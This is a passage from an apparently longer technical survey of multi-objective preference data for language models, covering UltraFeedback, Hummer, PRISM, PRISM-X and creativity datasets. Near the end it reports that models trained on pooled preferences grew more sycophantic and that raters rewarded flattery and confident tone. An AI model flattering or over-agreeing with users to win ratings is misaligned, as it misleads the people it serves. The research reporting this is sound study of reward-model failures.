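The choice of which two responses to pair also affects how much the model improves. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compared several pairing rules on UltraFeedback's prompts. UltraFeedback's own rule raised the average score on four benchmarks by 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. MaxMin, which pairs high-scoring responses with low-scoring ones, raised it by 0.111. Most of MaxMin's advantage came from AlpacaEval 2 and TruthfulQA. MaxMin made the model slightly worse on a test of instruction-following.

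### Re-scoring 500 pairs

In 2026, *Helpful or Safe?* examined whether the binarized labels reflect general quality or a particular balance between helpfulness and safety. It re-scored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs and counted how often each scorer rated the chosen response above the rejected one. Two of the scores came from the multi-output reward model ArmoRM.

| Scorer | Agreement with the chosen–rejected order |
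|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a general reward model trained without UltraFeedback | 73.0% |
| ArmoRM's general score | 74.6% |
| ArmoRM's safety score, learned from BeaverTails | 45.2% |

Even the general scorers reproduced only about three quarters of the labels, which is normal for such data. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a different reward model and found 70–80% agreement with the labels in UltraFeedback and three other preference datasets.

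The safety scorer agreed with the labels 45.2% of the time. A scorer whose preferences were unrelated to the labels would agree 50% of the time, so the safety score is nearly unrelated to them, with a slight tendency to oppose them. The difference from 50% is statistically significant (p = 0.033), but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to just under 50%.

Many of UltraFeedback's prompts raise no safety issue. Suppose that 10% do, and that the safety scorer agrees with the labels half the time on the other 90%. For its overall agreement to be 45.2%, it would have to agree with only 2% of the labels on the prompts that do raise an issue. If 20% of the prompts raise one, it would have to agree with 26% of those labels. GPT-4 seems unlikely to have preferred the more dangerous response that consistently.

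A likelier explanation is that the safety scorer has a systematic preference even on harmless prompts. It was trained on BeaverTails, where nearly every question comes from red teaming and a detailed answer is often the dangerous one, so it may have learned to score short or cautious answers higher on every prompt. GPT-4 seems to have scored detailed answers higher, at least about vitamin D, so the two would rank answers differently even for a recipe or a history question. Repeating the analysis on prompts that raise a safety issue, and on pairs of answers of similar length, would test this.

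The result also can't show that binarization hid a conflict with safety, because none of GPT-4's four ratings covered safety. Measuring what binarization discards would require comparing the chosen–rejected labels with the four ratings behind them.

### Anchoring

When a model rates several objectives in one reply, an early score can influence the later ones. This problem, which people share only in part, is called anchoring. It arises because the model writes its reply one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it, including the scores already written.

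Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, asked GPT-4 to score summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order and in one reply. Coherence means that the sentences fit together, and consistency means that the facts match the article. A summary can easily have one without the other. The correlation between coherence and consistency scores was 0.315 for human experts and 0.979 for GPT-4, so collecting both scores from GPT-4 this way would have provided little more information than collecting one.

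Some of this gap may have other causes. The experts gave most summaries high marks for consistency, and ratings that hardly vary tend to have low correlations. GPT-4 might also have given similar scores if it had rated each quality in a separate query. A second experiment by Stureborg and colleagues is better evidence that order matters. They moved coherence to different positions in the reply and measured how well GPT-3.5's coherence scores matched the experts', using Kendall's tau, a correlation based on rankings. Putting other scores first lowered the correlation slightly, from 0.400 when coherence came first to 0.391 when it came second, 0.359 when it came third and 0.368 when it came last.

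UltraFeedback avoids the most direct form of anchoring. The template that Cui and colleagues published covers only instruction-following, so GPT-4 had no truthfulness score in its context when it rated instruction-following. But it rated four responses in the same reply, and its rating of the first may have influenced the other three.

If each query asks about only one objective, the model can't copy its scores from the others. Its errors on different objectives should then be less correlated, and the ratings are less likely to hide a conflict between two objectives. Separate queries don't remove a bias that affects every rating, such as a preference for long answers. They also cost more. UltraFeedback put four responses to a prompt in each query and needed about 64,000 queries per aspect, or 256,000 in all. Rating each response alone on each aspect would take about a million queries, and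 the model could no longer compare responses. A project could test the effect of separating objectives by rating a few hundred responses with one objective per query and again with all objectives together, then checking whether separate queries lower the correlations between objectives.

### How many pairs conflict

Zhang and colleagues found that in nearly 30% of UltraFeedback samples, an aspect favours one response while the overall preference favours the other. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two objectives favour different responses in other datasets. This happened in 12% of HelpSteer pairs with three attributes and 18% with all five. In BeaverTails, helpfulness and harmlessness favoured different responses in 54% of pairs.

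If the two labels were unrelated, they would conflict in 50% of pairs. The BeaverTails figure therefore fits the dataset creators' finding that helpfulness scores had no significant correlation with safety flags, although Li and colleagues describe it as a sign of strong conflict. The figure also rules out a strong halo effect. Some of the conflicts must be mistakes, since two annotators agreed on each label only slightly more than 60% of the time.

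### Hummer and its measure of conflict

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hummer*, measure conflict by its effect on a reward model. They first train the model on all the objectives in a dataset and record its accuracy on each, u(s) for objective s. They then make one copy per objective, train copy i further on objective i alone, and record its accuracy on every objective, ū(i, s). The Alignment Dimension Conflict (ADC) summarizes how much accuracy the copies lost on the objectives they weren't training on:

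ADC = average over i of [ Σ over s ≠ i of (min(ū(i, s) − u(s), 0))² / (n − 1) ]

Here n is the number of objectives. The min function turns any gain into zero, so a gain on one objective can't cancel a loss on another. Suppose a dataset has two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness. If extra training on helpfulness lowers accuracy on harmlessness by 10 points, and extra training on harmlessness lowers accuracy on helpfulness by 6 points, the ADC is (10² + 6²)/2, or 68. Its square root, about 8.2 points, is a typical loss.

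To build a dataset with a low ADC, Wu and colleagues started from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 picked the better response in each of 400 random pairs and named the objective that decided the choice. This produced 37 objectives, which GPT-4 reduced to six meant to compete as little as possible: accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. GPT-4 then scored the responses in every pair on all six. Each pair went into the set for the objective on which the two responses' scores differed most. The resulting dataset, Hummer, has about 46,000 pairs.

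| Dataset | Objectives | ADC | Typical loss, in points | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 2 | 85.0 | 9.2 | 56.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 67.2 | 8.2 | 68.3% |
| Hummer | 6 | 14.4 | 3.8 | 68.6% |
| Hummer, with adaptive sampling | 6 | 11.0 | 3.3 | 71.5% |

Adaptive sampling trains the reward model on more examples of the objectives where it performs worst. This sampling produced nearly all of the improvement on RewardBench, but most of the reduction in ADC came from the data.

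A dataset can have a low ADC even if its responses involve many trade-offs. Hummer's objectives include depth and conciseness, which compete. Suppose a long response beats a short one by 3 points on depth and loses by 2 on conciseness. Hummer assigns the pair to depth and drops the conciseness label, so the conflict is no longer in the data. Anthropic and Meta also used one objective per pair, but in Hummer, GPT-4 chose the objective after seeing the responses.

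A complete halo effect, in which every objective had the same labels, would also produce an ADC close to zero, because extra training on one objective could hardly harm the others. The measure is therefore more useful alongside evidence that the objectives differ.

Wu and colleagues also tested the reward models on pairs of a safe response and a response to a jailbreak. After extra training on UltraFeedback's instruction-following labels, the reward model preferred the jailbreak response at least 8.5 percentage points more often. Training on any one of Hummer's objectives raised that rate by no more than 4 points. The result suggests that UltraFeedback's labels can work against safety, and it is better evidence of this than the re-scoring study because the prompts were attempts to provoke harm. It also points to the instruction-following labels in particular, plausibly because a model that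 complies with a harmful request is following an instruction.

### Discarding conflicting pairs

A simpler approach is to discard pairs on which the objectives conflict. *Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate reward model for each objective and keeps a pair only if every model scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one. For the rice question, this filter would discard the pair of A and B, whichever was the chosen response.

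To test the filter, Xu and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model on harmlessness labels from PKU-SafeRLHF. They then trained it for helpfulness on different parts of a sample of 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The helpfulness column gives the win rate against the model before either kind of training.

| Data for the helpfulness training | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
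| None | 90.4% | 35.9% | 63.1% |
| All pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% | 64.4% |
| Only pairs that fail the filter | 43.1% | 74.1% | 58.6% |
| Only pairs that pass the filter | 91.0% | 43.4% | 67.2% |
| New pairs that pass the filter | 84.4% | 71.1% | 77.8% |

The filter protected harmlessness completely but removed most of the improvement in helpfulness. Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to the smaller amount of data. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on only the pairs that failed the filter, also a subset of the data, gave the highest helpfulness of all. Much of the improvement in helpfulness from UltraFeedback evidently comes from pairs in which the reward models rate the more helpful response as less safe.

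Xu and colleagues report an average gain of 13.37%, the difference in percentage points between the averages for all pairs and for the new pairs. The filter alone gained less than 3 points. To make the new pairs, they generated eight more responses to each prompt, added the original two, and picked the pair with the largest gap in helpfulness among those that passed the filter. The same method gained 7.8 points with HelpSteer2's prompts. In a test on those prompts, picking a passing pair at random instead lowered the helpfulness win rate from 62.9% to 55.0%, so both the filter and the choice of a large gap mattered.

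Helpfulness training erases much more of a model's safety gains in some experiments than in others. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the model kept only about 22% of its harmlessness gains after training on all the UltraFeedback pairs, and 56% after training on HelpSteer2. *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models which carry out tasks with tools kept 94% of their safety gains after later helpfulness training, and 90% when that training was stronger. The experiments used different models, data and tests, so the damage from conflicting pairs in one project is a poor guide to the damage in another.

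Discarding conflicting pairs also makes the balance between objectives harder to adjust, since a response that wins on every objective wins whatever the weights are. Suppose a developer trains on accuracy and creativity labels, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If A wins on accuracy and B on creativity, the weighted loss is

loss = −0.7 × log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − 0.3 × log σ(r(B) − r(A))

This loss is smallest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) is 0.7, which happens when r(A) is 0.85 higher than r(B). If the weights are reversed, r(B) should be 0.85 higher, and if they are equal, the two scores should be equal. Without pairs like this, on which the criteria disagree, changing the weights will produce nearly the same model.

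Li and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of data in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. More conflict made the models worse on both objectives, and with one method, 90% conflict left them little better than before training. But with less conflict, changing the weights had less effect.

### Keeping or repairing them

Zhang and colleagues keep conflicting pairs but reduce their influence. Their loss adds a term called preference divergence to the usual difference between the two responses. The term is negative when the other aspects also favour the winning response and positive when they favour the losing one. If the model doesn't yet prefer either response, the loss is 2.13 with a divergence of −2 and 0.13 with a divergence of +2. Training then gives about seven times as much weight to the pair where the aspects agree.

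On AlpacaEval 2, this loss gave Llama 3.1 8B a win rate of 19.4%, compared with 15.2% for ordinary training on the same mixture of labels. Zhang and colleagues got a higher rate, 21.0%, by training only on the 30% of pairs with the most negative divergence. Training on a random 30% gave 14.7%. In another test, training on the most conflicting pairs left the model worse than before training.

These results seem to give only limited support for discarding conflicting pairs. Zhang and colleagues assume that conflicts come mainly from poor data and not from real trade-offs. AlpacaEval 2 measures general quality, so it wouldn't show a loss of safety or of control over the balance between criteria. The pairs with the most negative divergence are also those in which one response is much better on several aspects, so the gain may come from clear differences as much as from the absence of conflict.

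Li and colleagues try to repair conflicting pairs by adding a third response that is better than both originals on every objective. For the rice question, this would be two accurate sentences that state what is uncertain. Their system trains one model per objective and combines these models to write, criticize and revise candidate responses. It keeps a candidate only if the models score it above both originals on every objective. The final training step teaches the model to prefer the new response to each of the old ones, so the objectives no longer conflict.

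The repaired data produced better models than several earlier methods on both HelpSteer and BeaverTails, but the new responses didn't always meet the standard set for them. When Li and colleagues scored them with outside reward models, the new BeaverTails responses were much safer on average than the safer originals but slightly less helpful than the more helpful ones. For some prompts, there may be no response that meets the standard. If a user wants working instructions for a dangerous chemical, making the answer safer means leaving out the part that made it helpful by the Peking team's definition.

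Other methods change the training step instead of the data. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* computes a separate loss for each objective and uses each loss to compute a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters. It starts from the weighted sum of these gradients and adds a correction that favours whichever objective would otherwise benefit least. This can overcorrect towards an objective that the user cares little about, so the method caps each objective's share of the correction at the weight the user chose. In experiments on summarization and safety with three model families, this gave better trade-offs than the methods it was compared with.

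No correction can help with a single conflicting pair, because the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. The method works on batches of many pairs, where a change that makes one answer safer may make another more helpful. *OrthAlign* (2025) instead confines the updates for different objectives to separate directions in the model's parameters, so later training interferes less with earlier training. With three objectives, it reports average gains of 5.3% in harmlessness, 3.3% in helpfulness and 4.5% in truthfulness over the strongest competing methods.

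## Accuracy, creativity and safety rated by the public: PRISM

NVIDIA's annotators and GPT-4 both worked from written descriptions of what each rating meant. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues let members of the public apply their own standards. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Of these, 1,396 held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. The sample includes groups matched to the British and American censuses, but as a whole it leans White, Western and educated, and all participants speak English.

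PRISM is unusual in including separate questions about factuality, creativity and safety, but the way they are asked makes the answers hard to use as preference labels.

### Seven ratings for the winner only

Before talking to any model, participants used sliders to show how much they agreed that an AI model should have certain qualities, such as producing "factual and informative responses". The survey recorded each slider position as a number from 0 to 100. Seven of these qualities came up again later: factuality, creativity, safety, helpfulness, fluency, diversity of viewpoints, and fit with the participant's own values.

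Each participant then wrote an opening prompt, and up to four models answered it. The participant scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as 1 to 100, and continued the conversation with the highest-scoring model. The researchers asked for two conversations on any subject, two about the participant's values and two about something controversial. They told the models to stay within 50 words so that length would influence the scores less.

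After the conversation, participants rated how well the winning opening response had performed on each of the seven attributes. They also rated how important each attribute had been in choosing it over the others. They could mark any attribute as not applicable.

People rated only the winning responses on the attributes, so PRISM has no per-objective comparisons. If Tomas had scored the two Moon stories in PRISM, he might have given B 90 and A 40 overall, then rated accuracy, creativity and safety for B only. The data would show that he found B creative, but not whether he noticed that A was more accurate. Researchers therefore can't count the pairs on which the objectives conflict, or fit objective weights to them in the usual way.

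A developer could still train a regression reward model on the ratings of the winning responses. Few of these would be bad, because participants were rating their own favourites, so the model would have little basis for predicting low factuality scores. PRISM also can't be used to calculate kappa for any attribute, because each response has only one rater. When two participants' ratings differ, the questions they asked usually differ too.

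### What people said mattered

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed PRISM to compare what participants said they wanted with what they rewarded. The average ratings for the three criteria were:

| Attribute | Importance stated beforehand | Performance of the chosen response | Importance in choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 88.7 | 79.2 | 79.4 |
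| Creativity | 69.8 | 63.7 | 62.1 |
| Safety | 80.5 | 85.1 | 72.1 |

The last column mostly reflects how good the chosen response seemed, so its numbers shouldn't be read as a set of weights. In Kirk and colleagues' analysis, participants' average performance ratings correlated with their importance-in-choosing ratings at 0.71 for factuality and 0.77 for creativity. People who thought their chosen responses were creative also tended to say creativity was why they chose them.

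For safety, the correlation was only 0.40. The chosen responses seemed very safe, and the rejected ones may often have seemed just as safe. If so, safety couldn't have decided many choices, however much participants cared about it.

The importance people stated beforehand correlated much more weakly with the reasons they gave later (0.15 for factuality, 0.27 for creativity and 0.30 for safety). Kirk and colleagues suggest several explanations. People may struggle to describe their preferences in the abstract, or may say what they think researchers want to hear. Perhaps none of the models offered what they wanted. Someone who cares about safety may also have spent all six conversations on subjects where it never came up.

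In the conversations rated for creativity, people mostly asked questions and rarely requested stories, so the ratings are weak evidence of readers' tastes in fiction.

### Three ways to measure an attribute

Chen and colleagues tested whether stated priorities predict the scores that people gave. They compared responses to the same prompt and let the weight on each attribute vary from person to person:

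weight on the attribute = β + γ × S

Here β is the average weight and S is how important the participant said this attribute was relative to the other six, in standard deviations. If people reward what they say they value, γ should be positive. A γ of 1 means that when S is higher by 1, the participant gives one extra point to a response that is one standard deviation better on the attribute.

This calculation needs a measure of every response's factuality, creativity and so on, including the losing responses. PRISM doesn't have one, so Chen and colleagues built three substitutes:

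- **Text proxies** are features that a computer can count. For factuality, the proxy is the number of figures and capitalised words per 100 words. For creativity, it is the variety of the vocabulary, and for safety, the number of cautionary phrases.
- **Lens composites** combine twelve text features, weighted by how well they predict participants' own ratings of the attribute.
- **Aggregate profiles** are the average ratings that other participants gave to the model that wrote the response.

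The table gives γ for each measure when all three are in the same analysis.

| Attribute | Text proxies | Lens composites | Aggregate profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | −0.36 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Creativity | −0.07 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Safety | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Average of all seven | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.85 |

Stated priorities show a clear connection with behaviour when analysed with aggregate profiles but seem to have none with text proxies, although the priorities and scores are the same. The difference between these two averages is statistically significant, but the average for the lens composites can't be reliably distinguished from either. None of the three estimates for creativity is distinguishable from zero.

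The zero is probably due more to the proxies than to the participants. An invented date raises the factuality proxy as much as a real one, and the proxies for factuality, creativity and safety had almost no association with how participants rated those attributes. Results from such proxies don't justify concluding that people don't know what they want.

Even the average of 0.85 for a one-standard-deviation change in priorities is small in practical terms, because the best and worst responses to a prompt were typically 52 points apart.

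The seven aggregate profiles were also highly correlated across the 21 models (0.92 on average), so people usually found the same models factual, creative and safe. As in HelpSteer2, each person rated every attribute, so a halo effect may have contributed.

Chen and colleagues checked whether this shared impression of quality explained their result. The average γ was 0.93 when they analysed the profiles without the other measures, and it fell to 0.29, still clearly above zero, when they removed the shared part. When they paired each priority with the profile of a different attribute, the average was −0.06. So participants did reward the particular qualities they had named, not just the better models. But the profiles describe whole models, so this finding doesn't show that people could tell which of two answers was more factual.

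### Length and formatting

Length and layout both mattered, although the survey didn't ask about them. Among responses to the same prompt, and after allowing for which model wrote each one, a response one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. The request for 50-word answers evidently hadn't removed the effect of length. Per standard deviation, lists and headings raised the score by 1.93 points, while refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" lowered it by 2.14. Cautionary phrases, the proxy for safety, made almost no difference.

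Of the twelve text features, length was also the most strongly associated with how factual people found the response they had chosen. This association may be partly justified, because the statement they rated combined "factual" with "informative", and longer answers usually contain more information. To measure accuracy, a survey should ask about it separately from informativeness.

Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback on other conversations gave length less weight when they scored responses, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. This held even when the researchers used only feedback from earlier conversations. Participants' rankings of the seven surveyed attributes didn't predict how much weight they gave to length. The software that searched the feedback found only about a fifth of the requests for shorter or longer answers, so these results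 are based on the most explicit ones.

### Turning survey answers into weights

Suppose a developer takes the average stated importance of factuality, creativity and safety and rescales the three numbers to add up to 1. The weights are 0.37, 0.29 and 0.34. For the Moon stories, the weighted sum is

0.37 × 4 + 0.29 × (−4) + 0.34 × 0 = 0.32

This gives a probability of 0.58 that a rater prefers the accurate story, compared with 0.94 for Ruth and 0.06 for Tomas. The survey weights are nearly equal because people can call every attribute important without giving anything up. Thirty-three participants gave all seven attributes the same rating.

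Asking people to divide 100 points among the attributes would at least force a choice. Showing them conflicting pairs, such as the two Moon stories, would be better still. Chen and colleagues also recommend asking directly about visible properties such as length, then checking the answers against the same people's later choices.

If a reward model's factuality score behaves like the text proxy, giving it a large weight won't give people more of what they mean by factuality. The results for aggregate profiles suggest that survey weights work better with scores based on people's own perceptions.

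Participants' stated priorities also did little to help predict their individual choices. In 65.8% of cases, a model trained on everybody's scores correctly predicted which of two responses a participant preferred. Adding stated priorities changed this figure by between −0.23 and +0.02 percentage points, depending on the method. Adding requests about length and formatting raised it by 0.13 points, and a better algorithm with no personal information raised it by 1.11 points.

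People differed in what they rewarded. For length, the standard deviation of the individual weights was about three quarters of the average weight. But most participants had only six conversations, too few to estimate anyone's weights well. When Chen and colleagues estimated the weights separately from two halves of each person's conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. A developer who wants individual weights would need far more data per person.

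### Does an accuracy label measure accuracy?

Basing scores on people's perceptions is reasonable for creativity but risky for accuracy, because people can be wrong. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how well crowdworkers spotted factual errors and whether a confident tone misled them.

Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. For some responses, the models were also instructed to write in a particular style. One pair of styles was cautious and uncertain, as if the model didn't know the topic, and authoritative and persuasive. The other pair was simple words, as if for a child, and technical language, as if from an expert. Crowdworkers saw the prompts and responses, but not the style instructions, and marked which kinds of error, if any, each response contained. They were told to check facts using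 Wikipedia or Google.

The style instructions could also have changed how many mistakes the models made, so Hosking and colleagues checked a sample of 300 responses themselves. The table excludes refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Responses with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Responses with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
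| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported fewer errors than the researchers in every style, and tone also misled them about which responses were more accurate. They found the most errors in cautious responses and the fewest in assertive ones, whereas the researchers found the fewest in cautious responses and about twice as many in assertive ones. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' labels could learn to score confident answers as more accurate. Hiring more crowdworkers wouldn't fix this, because averaging their labels reduces random mistakes but not shared ones.

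Complex language didn't have the same effect. Crowdworkers found about as many errors in complex responses as in simple ones.

Hosking and colleagues had 300 responses spread over five styles, so each percentage is based on about 60 responses, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could be two or three responses. They also acknowledge that they weren't strictly unbiased judges of their own experiment. They combined several crowdworkers' answers by taking the most common one, which discards any error that only one person noticed. These limitations are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 2.2% and 24.6%.

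An earlier part of the study has unusually direct evidence of a halo effect. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. The swap made the response irrelevant but didn't change whether its facts were true, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Crowdworkers still marked these responses as having more factual errors. They seem to have let their low opinion of a response affect how they judged its facts.

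Measuring agreement between annotators wouldn't have revealed the problem. Agreement on Gwet's AC1, a statistic related to the AC2 that Meta used, was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals. Hosking and colleagues describe this as good agreement, but AC1 can be high when one answer is rare. Two people who each flagged 15% of responses at random would score about 0.66. The 0.64 for factual errors is therefore compatible with annotators agreeing very little about which responses were wrong.

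Overall ratings weren't a better guide to accuracy. When a separate group rated the same responses from 1 to 5 for quality, refusals lowered the rating most, and factual errors had much less influence. In the experiment on style, assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68. Good answers may sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't show that tone caused the higher ratings. Even so, training on overall ratings could make a model more assertive as a side effect.

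Asking crowdworkers to check a response for errors also changed their overall ratings, which matched those errors more closely than the ratings of people who hadn't checked. A project that collects overall labels and labels for each criterion from the same person may therefore overestimate how much the listed criteria matter to ordinary users. It could avoid this by getting the overall labels from different people.

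PRISM gave participants no guidelines on what made a response good, so its factuality ratings are best read as measures of how factual a response seemed to them. Labeling actual accuracy requires annotators with the knowledge and time to check the response's claims.

### How much did individual data help?

In September 2025, nearly two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants returned to try models, some trained on their own scores. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of Llama, mostly with 8 billion parameters. The first had no extra training. The second learned from the pooled preferences of all PRISM participants. The third, a personalized version, learned from the same data but also learned a short code for each participant, which worked like ten extra tokens at the start of the prompt. The fourth had no extra training but received a written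 description of the participant. Participants didn't know which model was which.

| Version | Picked as best after one response | Average rating after the conversation, compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized training | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| Original model | 22.0% | — |
| Original model with a description of the participant | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

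Pooled training provided about three quarters of the improvement in ratings. Personalization added 1.46 points on a 100-point scale, but the difference between personalized and pooled training was no longer statistically significant when participants ranked the models after a full conversation. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who want different things may also ask about different things, so a pooled model can adapt to them through their prompts.

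The experiment used participants' overall scores, not their attribute ratings, so it shows how much these individual scores helped. It didn't test whether knowing how much weight someone gives to accuracy and creativity would help more.

The written descriptions of participants made the results worse. Some listed only facts such as age and employment, while others added a summary of the participant's stated preferences and past conversations. Response length explains much of the decline. The models with descriptions wrote the shortest opening responses, averaging 262 characters, compared with 306 for the original model and 355 for the trained ones. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of a response being picked by 1.57. Outdated preferences probably weren't the cause, since 92% of participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave still reflected their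 views. More capable models might make better use of a description.

Training on overall preferences affected sycophancy, which includes flattery and excessive agreement, as well as length. When GPT-5.4 graded the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits, the trained models scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy than the others. Nobody had asked for flattery, but at the same length and with the other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a participant rating 2.25 points higher. A separate label for sycophancy would let developers penalize it, provided that annotators could recognize it when it was directed at them.

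*SynthesizeMe!* (Ryan et al., 2025) reports a larger benefit from individual data. The method uses a person's past choices to write a description of them. These descriptions improved a language-model judge's accuracy by 4.4% when predicting choices on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The method improved a prompted judge, whereas PRISM-X compared personalization with training on pooled preferences, a stronger baseline.

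Language models are not yet a good substitute for asking people what they prefer. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and four conversations, and asked it to rank the models as that participant would. It picked the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants were not perfectly consistent either, ranking their highest-rated model first in only 68.8% of cases, although they made both judgments about the same conversations in the same sitting.

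## Labelling creativity in fiction and other open-ended writing

PRISM's participants rarely asked for stories, and they rated creativity only for responses they had already chosen. Volunteers had labelled creativity more directly for Open Assistant, the dataset that NVIDIA compared with HelpSteer. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote and judged its 161,443 messages (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*). In one task, they read a single message and the conversation before it, then rated the message on separate five-point scales for quality, creativity, humour and other criteria. In another, they ranked several replies to the same message.

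The project trained its reward models on the rankings and stored the ratings for later use. Anyone can compare the ratings of two replies and look for conflicting pairs. But a volunteer who sees one message can't know how many other people wrote the same thing, a limitation that matters more for creativity than for most objectives.

### What a rater needs to see

According to *Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues, 2025), psychologists generally call a piece of work creative if it is novel, surprising and valuable. The paper adds variety as a fourth criterion, because creative answers to a prompt tend to differ a lot from one another.

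| Part of creativity | Question | What a rater needs in order to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Is it good? | The response |
| Surprise | Does it defy expectations? | The response and some expectations |
| Novelty | Has somebody done this before? | Other texts |
| Variety | Do the answers differ from one another? | Several answers to the same prompt |

Suppose a model begins every bedtime story with a lonely lighthouse keeper. Each story might deserve a 4 for creativity, and neither those ratings nor a judgment of which of two stories is better would reveal the habit.

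Creativity can conflict with accuracy, as in the Moon stories, and with following instructions. If a user asks for a limerick, the most original poem may be one that isn't a limerick. But these criteria don't always conflict. The prompt "List a capital city in Africa" has dozens of accurate answers, so a model can vary its answers without making a mistake.

### MuCE: ratings from creativity tests

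Ismayilzada and colleagues built their dataset, MuCE, from ratings that psychologists had already collected, which they gathered by asking creativity researchers for data and searching a public repository. The rated responses come from creativity tests with tasks such as thinking of unusual uses for a rope. In one test, people wrote a story using the words "petrol", "diesel" and "pump". One low-rated story has a driver filling up before a long trip, while a high-rated one has a trucker, drunk on whisky, who sprays diesel into the air and starts a war.

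At least two people rated each response for creativity. The researchers dropped raters whose scores were uninformative and combined the remaining ratings into one score from 10 to 50. To make preference pairs from the English responses, they kept only responses on which the raters fully agreed, required the two scores in each pair to differ by at least 5 points, and labelled the higher-scoring response as chosen. They acknowledge that requiring full agreement may hide real differences of opinion.

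This produced 42,058 pairs, only 1,498 of them pairs of stories. About a quarter come from a test on the consequences of an imaginary event, such as society giving up money. MuCE therefore mostly covers inventive ideas, and a model trained on it may learn little about fiction.

### How four scores enter the loss

MuCE has one human label, creativity, and no separate human labels for its parts. Ismayilzada and colleagues calculate those automatically for each chosen response:

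- **Novelty** compares how widely the response's words range in meaning with the range in other chosen responses to the prompt.
- **Diversity** is the average difference in meaning between the response and those other responses.
- **Surprise** is how improbable a language model finds the response.
- **Quality** is the score from an existing general-purpose reward model.

These measures are rough substitutes. The novelty formula measures only the size of the difference, not its direction, so an unusually narrow vocabulary counts as much as an unusually wide one. Random typing would score very high on surprise.

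Each score is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the weighted sum multiplies the usual loss for direct preference optimization:

loss = (w₁ × diversity + w₂ × novelty + w₃ × surprise + w₄ × quality) × usual loss

The human ratings alone determine which response wins. The automatic scores determine how much each pair counts in training.

Suppose the chosen response in one pair scores 0.9 for novelty and 0.3 for quality, while the chosen response in another scores 0.1 for novelty and 0.9 for quality. If novelty has a weight of 1 and every other criterion has a weight of 0, the first pair counts nine times as much as the second. If quality also has a weight of 1, the multipliers are 1.2 and 1.0, so the pairs count almost equally and most of the emphasis on novelty is lost.

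In the experiments, which used Llama 3.1 8B and a similar Mistral model, training for novelty, diversity or surprise alone gave the best result on that measure, with little loss of quality. Adding quality at the same weight improved quality but reduced the score on the original target. Adding quality to a model trained for the other three together had the same effect.

They also varied the weights from 0 to 2. For most measures, a weight of 0.5 produced the largest gain, and higher weights added little or made the results slightly worse. This would be expected if the other weights were zero in these runs, because doubling the only nonzero weight doubles the loss on every pair and leaves the pairs' relative importance unchanged.

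Ismayilzada and colleagues' test with people is more informative than their automatic evaluation, which measured novelty, diversity and surprise with the same formulas they had used in training. In 320 comparisons, fifteen participants picked the more creative of two endings to an unfinished sentence. The model trained for novelty, diversity and surprise beat all four models it was compared with, including GPT-4o. The version also trained for quality did slightly worse. However, the test covered only four prompts, and the researchers used the responses from each model that had the best automatic scores.

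### LiteraryTaste: what readers say and what they choose

For *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), 60 readers answered a survey about their reading habits, favourite genres and the qualities they valued, such as an original style. Each reader then chose the passage they preferred in each of 100 pairs. The passages were about 150 words long and came from novels, poems, Reddit stories and language models. Chung and colleagues asked for one overall choice per pair, partly because they thought non-experts might find it hard to describe specific aspects of writing.

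Three readers judged each pair. Their agreement averaged 0.14 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people. If readers chose each side equally often, that score would mean two of them agreed about 57% of the time.

Chung and colleagues tested whether o4-mini, a language model from OpenAI, could predict a reader's choices from different kinds of information.

| Information about the reader | Choices predicted correctly |
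|---|---|
| Five past choices, picked at random | 56.5% |
| Survey answers | 61.4% |
| Survey answers and five past choices | 59.2% |
| A written profile based on 90 past choices | 61.4% |
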